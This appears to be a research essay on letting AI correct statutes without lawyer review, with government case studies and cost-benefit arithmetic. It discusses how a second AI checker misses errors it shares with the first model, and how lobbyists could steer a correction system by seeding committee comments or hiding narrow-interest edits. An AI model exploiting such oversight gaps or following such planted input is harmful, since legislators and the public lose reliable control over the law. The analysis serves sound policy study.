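Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to a legal code, 2% of which are wrong, and a lawyer spends ten minutes reviewing each change. All these numbers are invented.

| Share of wrong changes the lawyer catches | Wrong changes left | Hours of review | Hours per wrong change caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 167 | 12 |
| 30% | 14 | 167 | 28 |
| No review | 20 | 0 | – |

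A good reviewer and a poor one would log the same hours, so the office could not tell from timesheets which it had. If the lawyer spent four minutes on each change, matching the Los Angeles court's pace, the review would take 67 hours, but the lawyer might catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

A single catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes remain. Suppose half of the 20 wrong changes contain visible slips and the other half contain mistakes that take an understanding of the law to spot. If the lawyer catches 82% of the first kind and 31% of the second, as Beck's workers did, about nine wrong changes would get through, and about seven of those would be the second kind.

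The table also leaves out correct changes that the lawyer rejects. If the lawyer rejected 5% of the 980 correct changes, 49 errors would stay in the code. Most would probably be trivial, but 49 is more than twice the number of wrong changes the AI proposed.

### Substitutes for reviewing every change

A lawyer could read a random sample of the changes and approve the whole batch if the sample contained no mistakes. If 5% of the changes were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 correct ones in a row would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A sample of 59 with no mistakes therefore supports an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence, and takes about ten hours to read. To support a rate below 1% with the same confidence, the lawyer would need a sample of 299 correct changes, which would take about 50 hours to read.

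These figures hold only if the lawyer notices every mistake in the sample. A lawyer who catches only 70% of mistakes would need to review 85 changes without finding any, instead of 59, to support the 5% limit.

Sampling can measure how common errors are, but it is a poor way to find a particular one. In the illustration, a sample of 59 has about a 30% chance of containing none of the 20 wrong changes. If a single change accidentally abolished a tax, even a sample of 299 would miss it 70% of the time. The sample could then support an error rate below 1%, and that rate might well be correct even though the tax had been abolished.

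A second AI model could check every change quickly, but it would catch fewer errors if it made the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it would catch 14 of the 20 wrong changes if its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's. If ten of the 20 come from a misreading that both models share, it will approve all ten and catch only seven of the others, leaving 13 wrong changes in place.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. So although a better model may misread a statute less often, another good model is more likely to repeat the misreadings that remain.

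Using a different kind of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of AI judge, at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. That model's developer warns that it may read negation and scope too literally, which would be a serious weakness when checking statutes. But the language models were told to watch for both and still made the same errors.

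Disagreement between two models is a useful sign that a change may be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is sound. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models on the same claims. In some cases both models accepted a false claim and rejected the true one, so there was no contradiction to reveal the error.

A checker also produces false flags. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its flags were wrong. All the models had trouble with subtle errors. Current models would probably score higher, but someone would still have to settle the disputed flags.

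A program can mechanically check the references and run sample cases for all 1,000 changes at almost no cost. But it will pass a well-formed clause that misstates the policy unless someone has written a sample case that exposes the mistake, and the rare serious errors tend to involve cases nobody thought of.

**Reviewing only risky changes.** An office could have its lawyers review only changes that affect amounts, dates, penalties, definitions or words such as "not", or only changes the AI is unsure about. Jain and colleagues tested sorting by confidence on 1,918 sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and groups of workers were right 80.6% of the time. When workers judged only the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, the combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when they also saw the AI's evidence.

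In research on radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues also concluded that it was usually better to divide cases between radiologists and the AI than to give radiologists AI help, because radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment badly. If corrections to statutes were divided this way, a lawyer would correct the doubtful passages independently instead of approving the AI's wording.

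When changes are sorted for review, mistakes classed as safe go unchecked. Based on Jain and colleagues' figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, roughly 125 of them in sentences it was confident about, which no worker checked. Sorting by type has the same weakness, since a harmless-looking comma could have defeated the Maine drivers' overtime claim. An office could estimate how many mistakes it was missing by also reading a random sample of the changes classed as safe, but the sample would probably miss a single disastrous mistake.

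Publishing changes some weeks before they take effect gives the people affected a chance to object. Estonia published its faulty gambling act only two days before it took effect, so outsiders had almost no time to notice the error. But a delay works only if somebody reads the change, understands it and has a reason to complain. Casinos had little reason to report that they no longer owed tax. People may also not know that a change concerns them until they have a claim. The original error also stays in force during the delay.

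## Government projects with more and less legal review

No government is known to have let AI change the text of a statute without a lawyer's review. Most real projects concern regulations or city codes, and most set out to remove rules rather than correct them, so they are only analogous to correcting statutes. Many also avoided writing new wording and getting a legislature to pass it, which are two of the harder parts of correcting a statute.

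The table compares seven projects on the same questions. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a cost-cutting group that the Trump administration set up in 2025.

| Project | Text | What the AI did | Who checked its output | Who approved the result | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2024–26 | City code | Listed provisions that require reports | City lawyers, then departments | The elected board | No published count |
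| US health department, 2019–20 | Federal regulations | Flagged broken citations | Subject experts | The department, without public comment | False flags, uncounted |
| Ohio, from 2020 | State regulations | Flagged outdated and duplicate rules | Agency staff | Agencies, and the legislature for some changes | None published |
| Virginia, from 2025 | State regulations and guidance | Flagged text to cut | Agency staff | Agencies | None published |
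| DOGE at the US housing department, 2025 | Federal regulations | Flagged text that went beyond the statute | Department staff | The department | Misread some sound rules |
| US transport department, 2026 | Federal regulations | Drafts new rules (planned) | Department staff (planned) | The department | A demonstration left out the rule itself |
| United Arab Emirates, from 2025 | Statutes | Proposes amendments (planned) | Unclear | The existing lawmaking bodies | None published |

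### San Francisco's reporting requirements

San Francisco's city code and the resolutions of its legislature, the Board of Supervisors, total about 16 million words. In 2024 the City Attorney's Office began searching them with STARA, the Stanford tool. Ho and colleagues give the fullest account of the project, but they built the tool and have an interest in its success.

The first search was for the city's own boards and commissions. Voters faced two rival ballot measures on them in November 2024, and nobody knew how many there were. The office's own searches had found 113. STARA found all of these and more than thirty others, and lawyers checked each result. The office's list had therefore missed at least a fifth of the total. Apolitical's *STARA*, a case study written with AI assistance, gives slightly different counts and puts the cost of running the tool at 86 cents, compared with an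 estimated $3,000 for the same search by hand.

The partners then tried searches on city fees, contract terms and minimum staffing levels before settling on provisions that require a department to write a report. These suited a first attempt because removing a reporting requirement usually affects nothing else in the law, whereas removing a permit rule can mean rewriting dozens of other rules.

STARA listed 528 required reports. The city could change 488 of them by ordinance, and most of the others were in the City Charter or tied to ballot measures. Lawyers reviewed all 488 and contacted every department responsible for one. They asked whether the department still produced the report, whether the reason for it still held and whether deleting the requirement would have side effects. Some departments learned they were required to produce reports they hadn't known about. Others defended reports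 that looked obsolete but still served a purpose.

The wording of a provision often isn't enough to answer such questions. One provision required a report, due in 2018, on how the airport was naming a terminal after Harvey Milk, and an AI system could have noticed without help that the deadline had passed. But another required a report every two years on fixed newspaper racks, and its text doesn't show that the city no longer has any.

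According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025), the office proposed deleting 140 reports and reducing or merging 34 others. These 174 reports are 36% of the 488. Ho and colleagues say that the work took about two months from the first idea to the proposed ordinance. David Chiu, the city attorney, said that the tool had saved "countless hours" and that his office would never have undertaken the project without it. Apolitical reports that the scan took minutes, but everything after it took about as long as it would have without AI. STARA only flagged provisions and people decided on every change, so the project was less automated than semi-autonomous correction.

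Each department helped decide whether to delete the reports it had to write, and it had a reason to favour deletion because it would have less work. The Planning Department said that it failed to produce about half of its recurring reports and knew of no complaints. In a 2023 report, it overstated evictions by 1,600, or roughly 40%, and nobody noticed. This is decent evidence that few people read the reports, but the department was not a neutral judge of their value. The Board later restored several reports that other people wanted, including domestic violence data from the police and the district attorney, reports on sexual harassment, and figures on small businesses (Mission Local, 2026).

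The ordinance was 362 pages long by the time the Board considered it. Mission Local's *S.F. supervisors balk at 362-page city code rewrite* (2026) reports that Angela Calvillo, the Board's clerk, told a committee in June that the official summary left out some of the changes. She and a member of her staff sometimes had trouble working out what the ordinance changed. Supervisor Myrna Melgar ran the text through Claude to understand it. The Board delayed the vote by two weeks, then passed the ordinance 7 to 4 on 14 July 2026. The same seven members gave it final approval a week later, according to San Francisco Public Press' *City Hall Debate*.

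Some objections concerned policy. The ordinance cut audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. The audits were not obsolete, and Jackie Fielder, who voted against the ordinance, called their frequency crucial to civil liberties. Shamann Walton complained that everyone except the public had been given a chance to comment. Ho and colleagues point to public hearings, including one at the Planning Commission, but a resident would have needed to know which of several hundred changes to ask about.

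The ordinance also went out of date during the thirteen months between its introduction and the July vote. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the Board took out a section on equal pay reports because another ordinance had already abolished them. In June, Melgar had singled out equal pay as an example of a change that deserved scrutiny. The Board also dropped a section of the Transportation Code and amended a different one to fit a second recent ordinance. A change that a lawyer correctly approved can be wrong a year later, so any large package of statutory corrections would need a fresh check against current law just before the vote, and software could do most of the checking.

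The same minutes contain two ordinary drafting errors that a spelling checker would have missed. The ordinance's old title mentions a "Safe Oversight Parking" programme, which the new title corrects to "Safe Overnight Parking", though whoever typed the minutes may have introduced that error. The Board also changed "bi-annual", which can mean twice a year or every two years, to "semi-annual".

The number of reports the final ordinance removed is uncertain, but it is probably a little under 174. Ho and colleagues give 174 as the number deleted or consolidated "as enacted", but that was already the count in June 2025, before the Board restored some. The next package of this size may be split up before a vote. San Francisco Public Press reports that Calvillo told the June committee meeting she would send overly complex legislation to the City Attorney to be divided into "bite-sized ordinances".

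### The US health department's broken citations

The project most similar to correcting statutes is a clean-up of regulations by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), because it mostly repaired wording rather than cutting rules. In 2019 HHS searched its regulations with RegExplorer, a tool from the consulting firm Deloitte. RegExplorer predates modern language models and relies on keywords, groups of similar passages and links between citations. It flagged nearly 300 broken citations and more than 50 rules that still required people to submit paper documents in three or four copies.

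HHS made the corrections in a single rule, *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative* (2020). Bloomberg Law's *AI Tool Will Examine Health Rules for Errors, Inconsistencies* (2020) reported nearly 100 corrected citations. HHS named subject experts, not lawyers, as the people who validated the AI's findings.

ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, later published interviews with some of the officials involved. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare had found a fair number of false flags, such as outdated citations that the agency had already dealt with elsewhere. Tracing each flag back to its context also took a lot of time because the list was so long. Experts at the Food and Drug Administration thought the tool had done a "pretty good job" but found mistakes too. Neither agency gave a count of the errors, and the 200 or so citations that HHS left alone can't be used as one because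 the rule covered only part of the results.

ACUS treats an inaccurate cross-reference as a matter with an objectively correct answer. Whether a citation is broken does have such an answer, but the right replacement can take work to identify. In 2004 HHS split § 413.86, a long section on payments for training doctors, into nine new sections. At least three provisions still cited the old section in 2020, and each needed a different correction. One should have cited § 413.76, another § 413.75(b), and a third everything from § 413.76 to § 413.83. A program that replaced every citation to the old section with the same new one would have got at least two of them wrong.

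HHS skipped the usual public comment period because, it said, the changes would have "no substantive impact". That is debatable for at least one of them. In its rules on traineeships, HHS replaced "misconduct of science", a phrase it called outdated, with "research misconduct", and pointed to a newer definition. The older definition, which HHS had withdrawn in 2005, covered fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and other serious departures from accepted practice. The newer one covered only the first three. HHS had made that policy choice years before, so the edit arguably only brought the rules up to date. But the change could still have mattered to a trainee accused of some other serious departure.

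The rule's explanatory notes also contain reference errors. One note says part 1388 of the regulations had moved to part 1328, and the next says it had moved to part 1386. These errors have no legal effect because they are outside the operative amendments, but they got through review in a document meant only to correct wrong numbers.

HHS said it would use AI for more ambitious reviews. But two months later it ruled out using AI in a planned programme of regular reviews, because AI could not easily judge whether a regulation met the legal criteria. It withdrew that programme in 2022. Ho and colleagues found no later mention of the clean-up in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

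### Ohio's lottery and racing rules

Ohio used RegExplorer on a larger scale. The state announced the tool in 2020. Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, later said it had enabled Ohio to remove 2.2 million words and nearly 900 rules from its administrative code. AI also helped identify one package of reforms that the state expected to save $44 million and 58,000 hours of work over ten years.

Ho and colleagues examined which rules Ohio had removed. By its 2024 report, the state had rescinded about 930 rules. Of these, 517 governed instant lottery games that it no longer ran, and 179 were duplicate horse racing rules. Together they make up three quarters of the total. But lottery rules are short, and nearly all the deleted words came from university policies and from building and fire codes, which the universities and the state already published elsewhere.

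It is unclear how much of this needed AI. The Lottery Commission helped identify the outdated games, and it presumably knew which tickets it had stopped selling. One of the more useful reforms let the tax department contact people electronically instead of sending 600,000 certified letters a year, saving an estimated $3.4 million annually. That idea seems to have come from the agency itself.

The lack of reported disasters in Ohio is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy. An agency that wrongly deletes the rules of a lottery game nobody can play is unlikely to receive complaints. RegExplorer remains on the market, and in January 2026 Deloitte and the software company Be Informed launched a new product, RegExplorer Reengineer.

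### Virginia and Vulcan Technologies

Some projects were promoted as ways to rely less on lawyers and staff. Vulcan Technologies, a startup founded in April 2025, won a contract from Virginia about a month later, although it had never deployed its AI at scale. One of its founders said the company wanted to help elected officials get around unelected bureaucrats and "circumvent delays and consultants and lawyers".

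McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Vulcan says its software brings together laws, regulations and court decisions and can propose new statutory or regulatory text with citations. In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use it, aiming to cut regulation by a third.

By then agency staff had done most of the work by hand. Youngkin had set a target of 25% in 2022, and for three years coordinators at 66 agencies went through the state's regulations provision by provision. The state's Office of Regulatory Management says agencies streamlined about 35% of regulations, cut 49% of the text of guidance documents and saved an estimated $1.4 billion a year. These results mostly reflect the manual review, so they are poor evidence for Vulcan's software. Agency staff reviewed the AI's output too and corrected for its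 limitations.

Reeve Bull, who directed the office, has promoted the programme as a model for other states. Ho and colleagues object that Vulcan has not published its method for classifying provisions, including how it decides that a regulation has no basis in current law, and that nobody has independently audited it. They have a stake in the dispute, since they favour research partnerships like their own over buying from vendors. But their objection is easy to test, and Vulcan could answer it by publishing its method and an error count.

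McQue's article linked Vulcan to the US Department of Education and to a South Carolina group called DOGESC, but Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, replied that the company did not work with either. Jones also said that nobody had asked Vulcan for comment, while according to the article, the company did not respond. Youngkin left office in January 2026, and it is unclear how much Virginia's agencies still use the software.

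### DOGE and the US housing department

DOGE planned a much larger project than Virginia's. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that DOGE had proposed an AI tool to scan about 200,000 federal rules and mark half of them for elimination. The White House said it had not approved any single plan. A month later DOGE presented SweetREX, a system built on Google's Gemini and intended to look for regulatory text that no statute required.

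The Department of Housing and Urban Development had already tried a DOGE tool. According to a presentation that the Post obtained, the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee said that the AI had misread some correct regulations during this trial. A department spokesperson told the Post that the technology would add to the judgment of its staff, not replace it. At more than 100 sections each working day, though, staff would have had little time to compare each one with the statute behind it.

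Ho and colleagues also cite a May 2026 report by the news site FedScoop that the department was given "explicit instructions" to choose repeal by default. In San Francisco, a reporting requirement stayed in the code unless lawyers and a department had agreed to change it. When repeal is the default, a rule disappears unless somebody defends it, so reviewers who are busy, unsure or careless remove more law instead of less.

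Another DOGE tool, which examined contracts rather than law, made much cruder mistakes. It valued more than a thousand Department of Veterans Affairs contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The department cancelled at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged.

To repeal a federal regulation that an AI system has flagged, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give a reasoned explanation, just as it does for a new rule. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a car safety rule because the agency had not explained it adequately. An agency that repealed a rule because an AI system had misread the statute would probably lose in court too, if someone affected could afford to sue.

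In November 2025 the head of the federal personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. There seems to be no public count of the rules that agencies have repealed because of DOGE's tools.

### Gemini at the US transport department

The Department of Transportation plans to have AI write regulations, mainly to save time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes a plan to speed up deregulation by having Gemini draft supporting text for new rules. ProPublica, which broke the story in January 2026, reported that the department's general counsel had told staff the rules didn't need to be perfect, only "good enough".

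Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, told Stokel-Walker that governments could use AI but not as an excuse to cut corners. A judge can strike down a rule if the agency skipped required procedures. Errors in AI drafts are also not always obvious.

In one demonstration, the AI produced a notice of proposed rulemaking that explained the rule but omitted the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Any official who read the document would have noticed the omission, but might well have missed a wrong cross-reference in a complete rule. As late as August 2026, Ho and colleagues had only the announced plans and this demonstration to report.

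### The Emirati plan

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than the other governments in this section, because its plan would have AI regularly propose amendments to statutes. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the system. The system would connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, so that AI can track the effects of a law and suggest changes to it. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said that this would make lawmaking faster and more precise. The government expected it to cut the time lawmaking takes by up to 70%.

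The Financial Times quoted several researchers on the plan. Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School said it aimed to turn AI into a kind of "co-legislator" and called it very bold. Vincent Straub of Oxford University warned that AI models still invented things and were unreliable. Models have improved greatly since then, and the main uncertainties are now whether a lawyer has to review each proposed amendment and whether any proposal has become law.

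A lawyer's review would matter more in the Emirates than in most countries. The Federal National Council, the nearest thing to a parliament, can debate a bill and suggest changes but can't block it. If officials accepted an AI amendment without checking it, no elected chamber would have the power to stop it.

### AI-written law and the absence of a ban

McQue reports that no regulations limit the use of AI to write laws or require a human drafter, so governments that keep lawyers involved do so for other reasons. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, told McQue that a lobbyist might give an AI-written amendment directly to a committee chair, who could add it to a bill without sending it to the lawyers at legislative counsel. Priestley did not know of any case where this had happened.

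The nearest known case is from Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. In 2023 a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, had ChatGPT write an ordinance on replacing stolen water meters. He presented it to the 36-member council without changing a word or mentioning ChatGPT, and it passed unanimously. It was a new local ordinance, not a correction, and the council's lawyers may have read it as usual. But none of the other councillors knew ChatGPT had written it until Rosário told them after it became law. Other legislators may have done the same without disclosing it.

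## Arguments for and against correction without a lawyer

Few people, if any, argue in print that AI should correct statutes without a lawyer reviewing each change. Most who want more AI in lawmaking want faster checking and expect lawyers to stay involved. Anyone arguing for removing the lawyer therefore has to start from premises that others have used to support milder proposals.

Luukas Ilves, who built the Estonian error-checking tool, wants faster checking. He told modparl that he expects people in government to develop better versions that include the drafting guidance their lawyers follow. He has also considered having his tool email a committee's chair whenever it flags a serious problem. In both cases people would still decide what to change. Ho and colleagues, who say they are not proposing "the automation of reform", likewise want AI to reduce the work of finding errors while lawyers,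 agencies and legislators decide what to do about them.

Michał Araszkiewicz and Monika Florczak-Wątor make perhaps the boldest claim for AI. In an article summarised by Bar-Siman-Tov (2025) in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they call its use in drafting "a constitutional imperative" because it would help legislatures make law clear and consistent. But they mean AI that helps drafters find information and errors. Parliaments use AI in the same supporting role. In Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues' *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context* (2024), which covers 14 countries and the European Union, every use was "purely assistive".

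### Lawyers miss errors

Lawyers miss errors that AI can find, so their approval may seem to add little. Annely Akkermann, who chairs the Estonian parliament's finance committee, told reporters that nobody had noticed the gambling tax error, although she, the committee's staff and the Finance Ministry's lawyers had read the bill. According to SoloAzar, she said it was the first clerical error in one of her own bills in 12 years. Aivar Kokk, another committee member, has said that the issue did come up in the committee. Whichever account is right, parliament passed the faulty clause.

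However, finding an error is a different task from judging a proposed correction. A lawyer reading a long bill can easily miss one wrong word, but would probably recognise the mistake once an AI system had highlighted it. Akkermann's experience therefore supports adding AI, but gives little reason to remove the lawyer.

A better reason for correction without a lawyer is that lawyers also reject good corrections. In the earlier illustration, an AI system proposes 1,000 changes, 20 of them wrong. A lawyer who catches 70% of the wrong changes and rejects 5% of the right ones prevents 14 mistakes but leaves 49 errors in the law. Leaving aside the cost of the lawyer's time, the review does more good than harm only if the average mistake is more than 3.5 times (49 / 14) as harmful as the average uncorrected error. That seems quite likely for old statutes, because officials and courts have often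 learned to work around the old errors but would not expect a new mistake.

A lawyer's review is much easier to justify when the tool is less accurate. If a tool made 244 changes and 199 of them were unnecessary, as in the example of false flags, the same lawyer would reject about 139 of the unnecessary changes and wrongly reject only about 2 of the 45 real corrections. An office can find out which situation it is in by giving its lawyers a mixture of good and bad proposals and measuring how often they approve bad ones and reject good ones.

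### There are too few lawyers

Law also grows faster than lawyers can maintain it. Ho and colleagues report that the US Code gains about a million words a year on average. After California restructured its trial courts, a state commission began listing the statutes that the change had made obsolete. It published its first report in 2002 and its ninth in 2022.

The lawyers who would review AI corrections are already busy. The Economist (2026) reports that lawyers still oversee bills that American state legislators draft with AI, but have crushing workloads. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) presents the flood of AI-written bills in the US House as the latest strain on an institution that has been losing capacity for decades. AI can also increase the amount of text to review. Bar-Siman-Tov describes a case in which Italian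 senators faced millions of amendments intended to obstruct a single bill. Reading a million amendments at one per second would take more than eleven days without a break, and language models make such amendments much easier to produce.

One answer is to hire more lawyers. Daniel Schuman, an American advocate of congressional reform, has long urged Congress to rebuild its expert staff. Another answer is to give the existing staff better tools. Sanders and Schneier (2025) suggest in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that one AI tool could help a legislative office as much as several extra employees, at far lower cost.

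The number of lawyers a country needs depends mostly on how long each correction takes to review. Suppose the US Code contained one drafting error in every 5,000 words, or 6,600 in all. If each correction took ten minutes to review, one lawyer could finish in 1,100 hours, or about seven months. If each took a full day, the work would take one lawyer 30 years or ten lawyers three years. Ten minutes is plenty for a misspelling, but a day is more realistic for a correction like the Estonian clause, where the lawyer has to read drafts, memoranda and a second act. The shortage of lawyers is therefore most serious for difficult corrections, which are also the most dangerous to make without a lawyer.

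### Delay leaves known errors in force

Delay in correcting a statute can be expensive. Estonia lost roughly €2 million a month, but most of its delay came from the parliamentary process and the tax calendar, and little came from lawyers. In the American retail glitch, Congress caused the delay of more than two years. Removing the lawyer's review would have saved perhaps a few days in either case. To save months, a government would also have to remove the legislature's vote, which needs a much stronger justification.

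The argument from delay is stronger for small errors that nobody gets round to correcting. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors has a rule that most of the city's advisory bodies should have an expiry date, so that the Board must periodically reconsider each one. In 2024 a civil grand jury found that about three quarters of them had no such date, according to Ho and colleagues. Software could apply a rule like this without anyone needing to remember it.

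The software could send each correction to a lawyer with a deadline. An office could also record when each correction enters and leaves each stage, to see whether most of the delay comes from waiting for lawyers. If it does, the office would have a reason to let some corrections through without a lawyer's review.

### Lawyers add cost and have interests of their own

Lawyers cost money, and people sometimes suspect them of wanting the law to stay complicated. A co-founder of Vulcan Technologies, the startup that Virginia hired, listed lawyers among the obstacles that its software would help elected officials get around.

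This suspicion doesn't fit legislative counsel well, since they generally earn a salary and gain nothing from an extra error. Outside drafters are a bigger worry. Sanders and Schneier cite research finding that the American state legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. Lobbyists draft for free because they want to influence the result. A government that replaced its own lawyers with a company's software might introduce a new outside interest. Ho and colleagues ask how San Francisco or California, which both regulate AI companies, could be sure that a vendor of legal reform tools had no ulterior motives.

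Review is cheap compared with the worst errors. At €100 an hour and ten minutes a change, reviewing 1,000 changes costs about €16,700. One month of the Estonian error cost about 120 times as much, so review would pay for itself if it prevented one mistake of that size in every 120 batches of 1,000 changes. A batch of spelling corrections is unlikely to contain such a mistake, so the cost argument for skipping review is stronger there.

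### Most corrections are easy to reverse

Software can restore a statute's old wording in seconds, so if people noticed wrong corrections quickly, a government might reasonably accept a few in return for repairing many more errors.

But restoring the text does not undo what happened while the wrong text was in force. When Estonia's error became public, gambling operators said they were willing to keep paying. The Finance Ministry replied that voluntary contributions could not legally count as tax, according to Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*. The casinos donated about half of the estimated loss, and the state could not demand the rest. Other losses are harder to repair with money. A tenant whose housing benefit stopped because of a wrong edit might have been evicted before the text was corrected.

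A government also has to learn of a mistake before it can reverse it. In 1952, the editors of the US Code left out the rule that let small-town banks sell insurance, and the Supreme Court did not confirm that it was still law until 1993. How quickly a government can reverse a mistake matters much less than how long a typical mistake goes unreported. Mistakes that hurt somebody who can afford to sue will probably be reported soon, but those that benefit the only people who read the clause, as with the casinos, could last for years.

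### Models are improving quickly

Bar-Siman-Tov wrote in 2025 that language models were worse at drafting laws than expert lawyers, "at least presently". Much of the published evidence on AI and statutes comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, and models have improved greatly since. A rule that requires a lawyer because of those results could stay in force after the results no longer apply to current models.

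Lawyers' wrong rejections also matter more as models improve. If only one of 1,000 proposed changes were wrong, a lawyer who rejected wrong and correct changes at the same rates as before would prevent 0.7 mistakes on average and leave about 50 errors in place. The review would be worthwhile only if a mistake did more than 70 times as much harm as an uncorrected error. That is plausible for a tax clause but not for an outdated citation in a reporting requirement.

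A model with a good average score can still do poorly on particular tasks, and its answers can vary from one attempt to the next. The Economist quotes a user in American state politics who sometimes runs a prompt ten or even a hundred times to find the right answer. Before letting a model correct statutes without a lawyer, a government would need to test it on unpublished errors of the relevant kind, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

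### Choosing a repair can be a choice of policy

Some errors can reasonably be corrected in two ways, with different effects. For example, the deadlines for the study of Estonia's gambling act contradict each other. Changing either date would remove the contradiction, but one of the changes would give the Finance Ministry two more years to report.

Ho and colleagues argue that people make political judgments even when they decide what to search for and which provisions to flag. The San Francisco ordinance, for example, proposed to abolish an annual report on whether city agencies were complying with the Better Streets Policy. Whether someone considers this report paperwork or oversight would depend on whether they trust the agencies.

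In 2014 Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman who was trying to revise the federal criminal code, asked witnesses how to keep the revision "policy neutral" and predicted that it would otherwise "go down in flames". Ho and colleagues add that legislators who do not know all the existing law may be unable to tell whether a revision is neutral.

However, voters do not elect legislative counsel either, so a lawyer has no more right than an AI system to choose between two policies. A good lawyer notices that there is a choice and takes it to the members. An AI system might learn to do this too. An office could test this by collecting past errors that experienced drafters agree had more than one reasonable repair, and counting how often the system refers them to a person.

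### Law needs accountable authors

Bar-Siman-Tov argues that replacing legislators with AI would undermine the idea that people live under laws made by representatives they have chosen. He thinks replacing human drafters would also raise serious constitutional concerns. A lawyer at least works for the legislature and can explain a choice to a committee. But human authorship does not guarantee that anyone will accept responsibility. After the Estonian error, Jürgen Ligi, the finance minister, pointed out to ERR News that the bill lacked the finance minister's signature.

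A more philosophical objection is that a text cannot be law unless its author intended it as law, and AI has no intentions. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) reject this, distinguishing between intending to make a law and intending its particular content. Ramiro Rosário intended to make a law when he gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt for Porto Alegre's ordinance on water meters, but no human intended most of the wording. Ordinary statutes have a similar gap. Rabanos and Spaić discuss the legal philosopher Francesca Poggi, who argues that members of a parliament share an intention to pass a text, but not an intention that it have one particular meaning.

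Rabanos and Spaić illustrate their view with a tribe that finds a book of rules and decides at a meeting to live by it. Later, a member of the tribe discovers that a thousand cats walking on typewriters produced the text and a person copied out whatever sounded sensible. The member announces that the tribe has no law. Rabanos and Spaić disagree because the tribe had been using the book as law. They conclude that AI output can be law for the same reason.

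This argument is a good answer to the claim that AI wording can never be law, but it supports AI-written bills that a parliament passes much better than it supports edits without a vote, because the tribe adopted the book at a meeting. An AI system that edits an enacted statute is more like a cat that types an extra page after the meeting, which the copyist then slips into the book. Rabanos and Spaić also leave open whether AI output *should* count as law.

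If a text is law because people treat it as law, secret changes by AI are risky. People might stop trusting a published code if they discovered them. Rosário said he had hidden ChatGPT's role because the council would not even have voted on the ordinance if it had known. A government could find out whether the public would accept AI changes by announcing the practice before it began.

### One mistake can recur across a whole code

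A model that misreads a phrase may repeat the mistake wherever the phrase appears, while a lawyer's misreading is usually confined to one bill. Palmirani and colleagues warn that some algorithms can treat "art. 3" and "art. 13" as similar because the strings look alike, even if the articles have nothing in common. A correction system with this weakness could change references throughout a code to point to the wrong articles overnight.

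Repeated mistakes are easier to find than isolated ones, however. Suppose a system makes 10,000 changes and one misreading makes 400 of them wrong. A lawyer who checked 59 changes at random would have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one of the 400. The lawyer would still have to recognise it as a mistake, but could then search for the other 399 and reverse them together. If the 400 mistakes were unrelated, finding one would not help the lawyer find the others.

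A system's mistakes are most dangerous when it changes the whole statutory code at once and people start relying on the new text immediately. A government could limit the damage by trying each kind of correction on one part of the code first. Mistakes would be harder to notice if many legislatures bought the same product, because their codes would all contain the same mistakes and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

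### Interest groups can steer small edits

*How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Schneier on Security, 2023) describes how AI could help lobbyists with "microlegislation", small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests. Amy McKay, the political scientist who coined the term, studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some amendments came directly from lobbyists' comments, and that an amendment was more likely to pass if the groups behind it had given money to senators on the committee.

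In 2023, Schneier and Sanders described a hypothetical system with three parts. The first writes many small changes to a bill and predicts whether a human reader would notice what each one does. The second estimates how much money each change would make for a client. The third identifies which legislators to approach, and how. They thought the technology for each part already existed.

Lobbyists could easily hide microlegislation in corrections because readers don't expect corrections to change policy. A lobbyist might not even need access to the correction system. If the system infers what the legislature meant from committee papers, a group could submit comments to the committee that make its preferred reading look like the obvious one.

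Fully autonomous correction of enacted law would also remove an obstacle to lobbying. In Schneier and Sanders's account, human lobbyists still have to supply money and access to legislators, because AI cannot do so by itself. If software could change the law without a vote, a lobbyist would only have to get the change past the software.

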